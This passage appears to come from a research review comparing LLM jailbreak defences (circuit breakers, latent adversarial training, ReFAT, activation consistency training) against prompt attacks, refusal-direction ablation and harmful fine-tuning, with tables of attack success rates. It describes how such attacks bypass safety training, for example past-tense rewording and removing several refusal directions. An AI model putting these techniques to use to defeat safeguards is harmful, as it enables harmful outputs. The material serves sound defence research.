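| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Activation edit | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |

Training against GCG protected the Mistral model from GCG but hardly at all from PAIR, so resistance can fail to carry over even between two prompt attacks. Rerouting lowered the success rates of both prompt attacks and activation edits, which suggests that one defence may cover both.

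Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found that the embedding attack in this test had been too weak. They changed how it searched and where it started, which raised its success rate from 15.7 to 57.2 percent on Mistral and from 9.6 to 51.7 percent on Llama 3 without extra computation. When they also allowed 20 responses to each request, it reached 100 percent on both. The last step gave the attack more tries, so only the first increase is a fair comparison with the original figures, but that increase still shows that the original test missed most of what the attack could do.

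In Piras and colleagues' results, the rerouted Mistral model seems to resist prompts better than edits. Removing several directions succeeded on 25.8 percent of requests, compared with 0.6 percent for GCG and 1.6 percent for the adaptive prompt. Removing five directions worked best, and removing seven lowered the rate to 18.3 percent, perhaps because good combinations become harder to find as the number grows.

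This gap depends on which prompt attacks the researchers chose. In Zou and colleagues' own test, PAIR succeeded 23.3 percent of the time on a rerouted Mistral model, close to the 25.8 percent for removing several directions. The two papers report very different rates for GCG (11.2 and 0.6 percent), so their test conditions probably differ. The model clearly resisted prompts with an optimized suffix, as in GCG, better than the strongest edit, but the evidence doesn't show the same for prompts that another model rewrites, as in PAIR.

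A much simpler prompt may also get past circuit breakers. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, tested harmful requests reworded in the past tense, like questions about history. Adding circuit breakers lowered the attack's success rate only from 51 to 47 percent on Qwen2.5 7B and from 38 to 36 percent on Gemma 2 9B. Zou and colleagues did not harden either model in their main tests, so the method may not have been well adjusted to them.

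### Training against changes to activations

At each step of latent adversarial training (LAT), an automated search finds a small change to the model's activations that makes harmful output more likely, and the developer trains the model to refuse despite it. Developers hope this will also protect against attacks nobody has thought of, because every successful prompt must also act through the activations.

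Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) replaces the search with directional ablation. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) calculate the refusal direction, remove it while the model processes some of the harmful requests, and train the model to refuse anyway. To do so, the model has to learn to use information orthogonal to the original refusal direction. Because training changes the activations, the researchers recalculate the direction every few steps.

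They compared these methods under both kinds of attack, using the same 400 requests and averaging the rulings of three judges, so their results are the most direct evidence on whether resistance to one implies resistance to the other. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Further training | GCG | PAIR | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
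| Llama 3 8B | Refusal examples only | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Against GCG prompts | 22.5 | 19.4 | 43.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Against embedding changes | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Against activation changes (LAT) | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Against ablation (ReFAT) | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Gemma 7B | None | 61.4 | 38.4 | 92.8 |
| Gemma 7B | Refusal examples only | 54.7 | 29.5 | 44.2 |
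| Gemma 7B | Against embedding changes | 14.9 | 14.8 | 64.4 |
| Gemma 7B | Against ablation (ReFAT) | 11.6 | 8.8 | 18.8 |

Models that became more resistant to prompt attacks gained little resistance to ablation. LAT reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 3 by two thirds, but ablation's by less than a sixth. Training Gemma against embedding changes made both prompt attacks much less effective, but ablation succeeded more often on this model than on the one trained only with extra refusal examples.

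Training against ablation also made models more resistant to prompt-based attacks. Compared with training on the same requests and refusals without ablation, ReFAT reduced PAIR's success rate from 29.1 to 11.5 percent on Llama 3 and from 29.5 to 8.8 percent on Gemma. On Mistral 7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 43.4 to 21.8 percent and that of ablation from 70.0 to 21.1 percent. General exam scores hardly changed.

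A further experiment suggests why. Yu and colleagues reran prompts that had already jailbroken the models, this time holding the activations' score along the refusal direction at its usual level for plain harmful requests. The prompts then largely stopped working. If prompts succeed partly by lowering this score, a model that can still refuse when the score is low should be harder to jailbreak with prompts too.

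The protection was incomplete. On Gemma, ReFAT did no better than refusal examples alone against hand-written templates, which succeeded 9.9 percent of the time in both cases. Some GCG prompts still succeeded against the hardened Llama model, often by making it answer in another language or in slang. The researchers had calculated the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions and suggest using more varied ones. They also tested ablation of a single direction, the same attack used in training. The results for the rerouted Mistral model suggest that removing several directions would be a harder test.

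### Why latent adversarial training can leave ablation effective

Latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model against changes to its activations, gives little protection from directional ablation. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) removed the refusal direction from each of three versions of Llama 2 7B and counted how many of 520 harmful requests each still refused. The ordinary chat model refused 20.4 percent, the LAT version 16.9 percent, and a version trained against embedding changes 38.1 percent.

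The difference between the first two is within the margin of error, so it is safest to conclude that LAT did not help on this model. Embedding training clearly helped, as it did on Llama 3 in Yu and colleagues' tests.

In the LAT model, two directions accounted for about 74 percent of the variation in how activations differed between harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54 percent in the ordinary model. Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions. The direction calculated from the LAT model was also the most effective one to remove from all three models. LAT may therefore have given the model a clearer internal signal for refusal, which an attacker can locate and remove more precisely.

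The two procedures also differ in scope. In this study, LAT disturbed the activations at one layer and limited the size of each change, while ablation acted at every layer and every token. A model could learn to correct a limited disturbance in its later layers and still be unable to recover from an edit made at every layer.

### Activation consistency training on reasoning models

Shah and colleagues tested a defence that protects well against prompts but leaves a direction that an attacker can subtract. Activation consistency training makes a model's activations for a disguised request match those for the plain version, by reducing

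‖activation for the disguised request − original activation for the plain request‖²

at the marker tokens just before the reply. Suppose the plain request produces (7, 4) and the disguised one (2, 1). The penalty is 5² + 3² = 34. Along the earlier refusal direction, the plain request scores 8 and the disguised one only 2.2, close to the scores of harmless requests. Training that moves (2, 1) towards (7, 4) therefore restores the signal that the disguise had weakened.

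The researchers trained each of five reasoning models to have matching activations for plain and disguised versions of the same request, using about 100 pairs per model. Against a fixed set of jailbreaks, the attack success rate fell to 4 percent or less on four of the models. When the researchers trained attacking models against the hardened versions, three of the five resisted almost every attack. A related method, which trains a model to give the same output for both requests instead of matching activations, did about as well on one model and was less reliable on the others. General exam scores fell by a few points.

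They then calculated the average difference in activations between the hardened and original versions of Qwen3 8B. Adding this difference to the original model's activations made it refuse nearly all the jailbreak prompts, and subtracting it from the hardened model's activations made that model comply with most of them. Training had thus added something close to a single refusal direction.

A successful prompt attack on this model would have to prevent the signal from forming, which the training makes hard, whereas someone who edits activations can remove the signal after it forms. Shah and colleagues did not test prompts optimized with the hardened model's own gradients, so its resistance to the strongest prompts is less certain than the low rates suggest.

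### What fine-tuning does to hardened models

A model that resists both prompts and ablation may still be vulnerable to fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues attacked hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, including ones with representation rerouting, LAT and ReFAT. After fine-tuning on harmful data, these versions refused around 10 percent of requests, about the same as an unhardened Llama 3 after the same attacks. ReFAT's resistance to ablation therefore gave it no visible advantage against fine-tuning.

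TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, did better. Its average refusal rate after harmful fine-tuning was 38 percent, and its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the unhardened model's. But TAR had removed much of the model's ability before any attack, lowering its exam accuracy from 45 percent to about 18. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, though correcting for this raised accuracy only to 24 percent.

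Some defences helped against weaker attacks. The researchers adjusted one, Booster, to resist an attack that used few training steps and little harmful data. On Qwen3 8B, it lowered the harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every version they tested scored at least 0.82. Resistance to tampering is therefore a matter of how much effort an attack takes, which a single success rate doesn't measure.

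### Whether easy ablation shows that safety training is shallow

Some researchers conclude from attacks like these that safety training is shallow. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Jain and colleagues that describes fine-tuning as a wrapper around abilities that remain underneath. The ease of ablation supports this view, as does the finding that models that have stopped refusing still have the harm signal.

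Unlearning provides similar evidence. In Che and colleagues' experiment, a single training step on non-hazardous biology papers raised scores on the hazardous questions by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. One step on harmless text could hardly have taught the model that much, so the knowledge must still have been there, and unlearning had only blocked the model from using it.

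The main objection is that an attacker with full access could defeat almost any trained behaviour. Schwinn and Geisler point out that in other areas of machine learning, attacks that can change a model's internal vectors without limit are expected to succeed every time. Their embedding attack had a 100 percent success rate on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B and the models with circuit breakers. If such an attack always works, we can't tell from its success how deep the training went.

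A simple calculation makes the objection precise. The strength of a result as evidence for shallow training is

P(attack succeeds if training is shallow) / P(attack succeeds if training is deep)

An unlimited attack is almost certain to succeed whether a model's training is shallow or deep, so its success is almost no evidence for either. If removing one direction would succeed on 90 percent of models with shallow training and 30 percent of models with deep training, success would be three times as likely with shallow training, so it would be moderate evidence of shallowness.

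The objection is therefore strong against unlimited embedding attacks and fine-tuning, but weaker against ablation of a single direction, a simple edit that does not always work. Ablation succeeded on 53.3 percent of requests on Llama 3 8B and 10.4 percent after ReFAT, so training can make a model resist it. An ordinary model that does not resist it lacks a protection that developers could have added with little effort.

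The power of white-box attackers also doesn't easily explain accidental damage. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. A developer adapting a model for customer service could therefore weaken its safeguards unintentionally. But the benchmark reports the most harmful of up to 40 settings even for harmless data, so a typical developer would probably do less damage than its scores suggest.

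Ease of removal is still an imperfect measure of depth. If training teaches a model a general rule for refusing, the model might represent refusal along one clear direction, which would make the rule easy to remove. The LAT results on Llama 2 fit this possibility, since the training seems to have concentrated the refusal signal without making ablation harder. "Shallow" can also mean that training leaves harmful knowledge in place, as refusal training does by design.

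*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) treats dependence on one refusal mechanism as a fault that training can correct. Its method finds a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing, trains the model to refuse without it, and repeats the process with all the earlier directions removed. This is meant to produce several directions that can each cause refusal alone, so that an attacker would have to find and remove all of them. ReFAT instead strengthens the existing mechanism against the loss of a direction.

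Comparing refusal with other trained behaviours would help to settle the dispute. Researchers could train a model to follow a harmless habit, such as always answering in French, with as many examples as they use for refusal. They could then calculate a direction for each behaviour, remove each in the same way, and check that the model's other abilities survive. If the French answers disappeared as easily as the refusals, the ease of removing refusal would reflect how language models store many learned behaviours. If the model kept answering in French but stopped refusing, researchers would have better grounds for calling its safety training unusually shallow.
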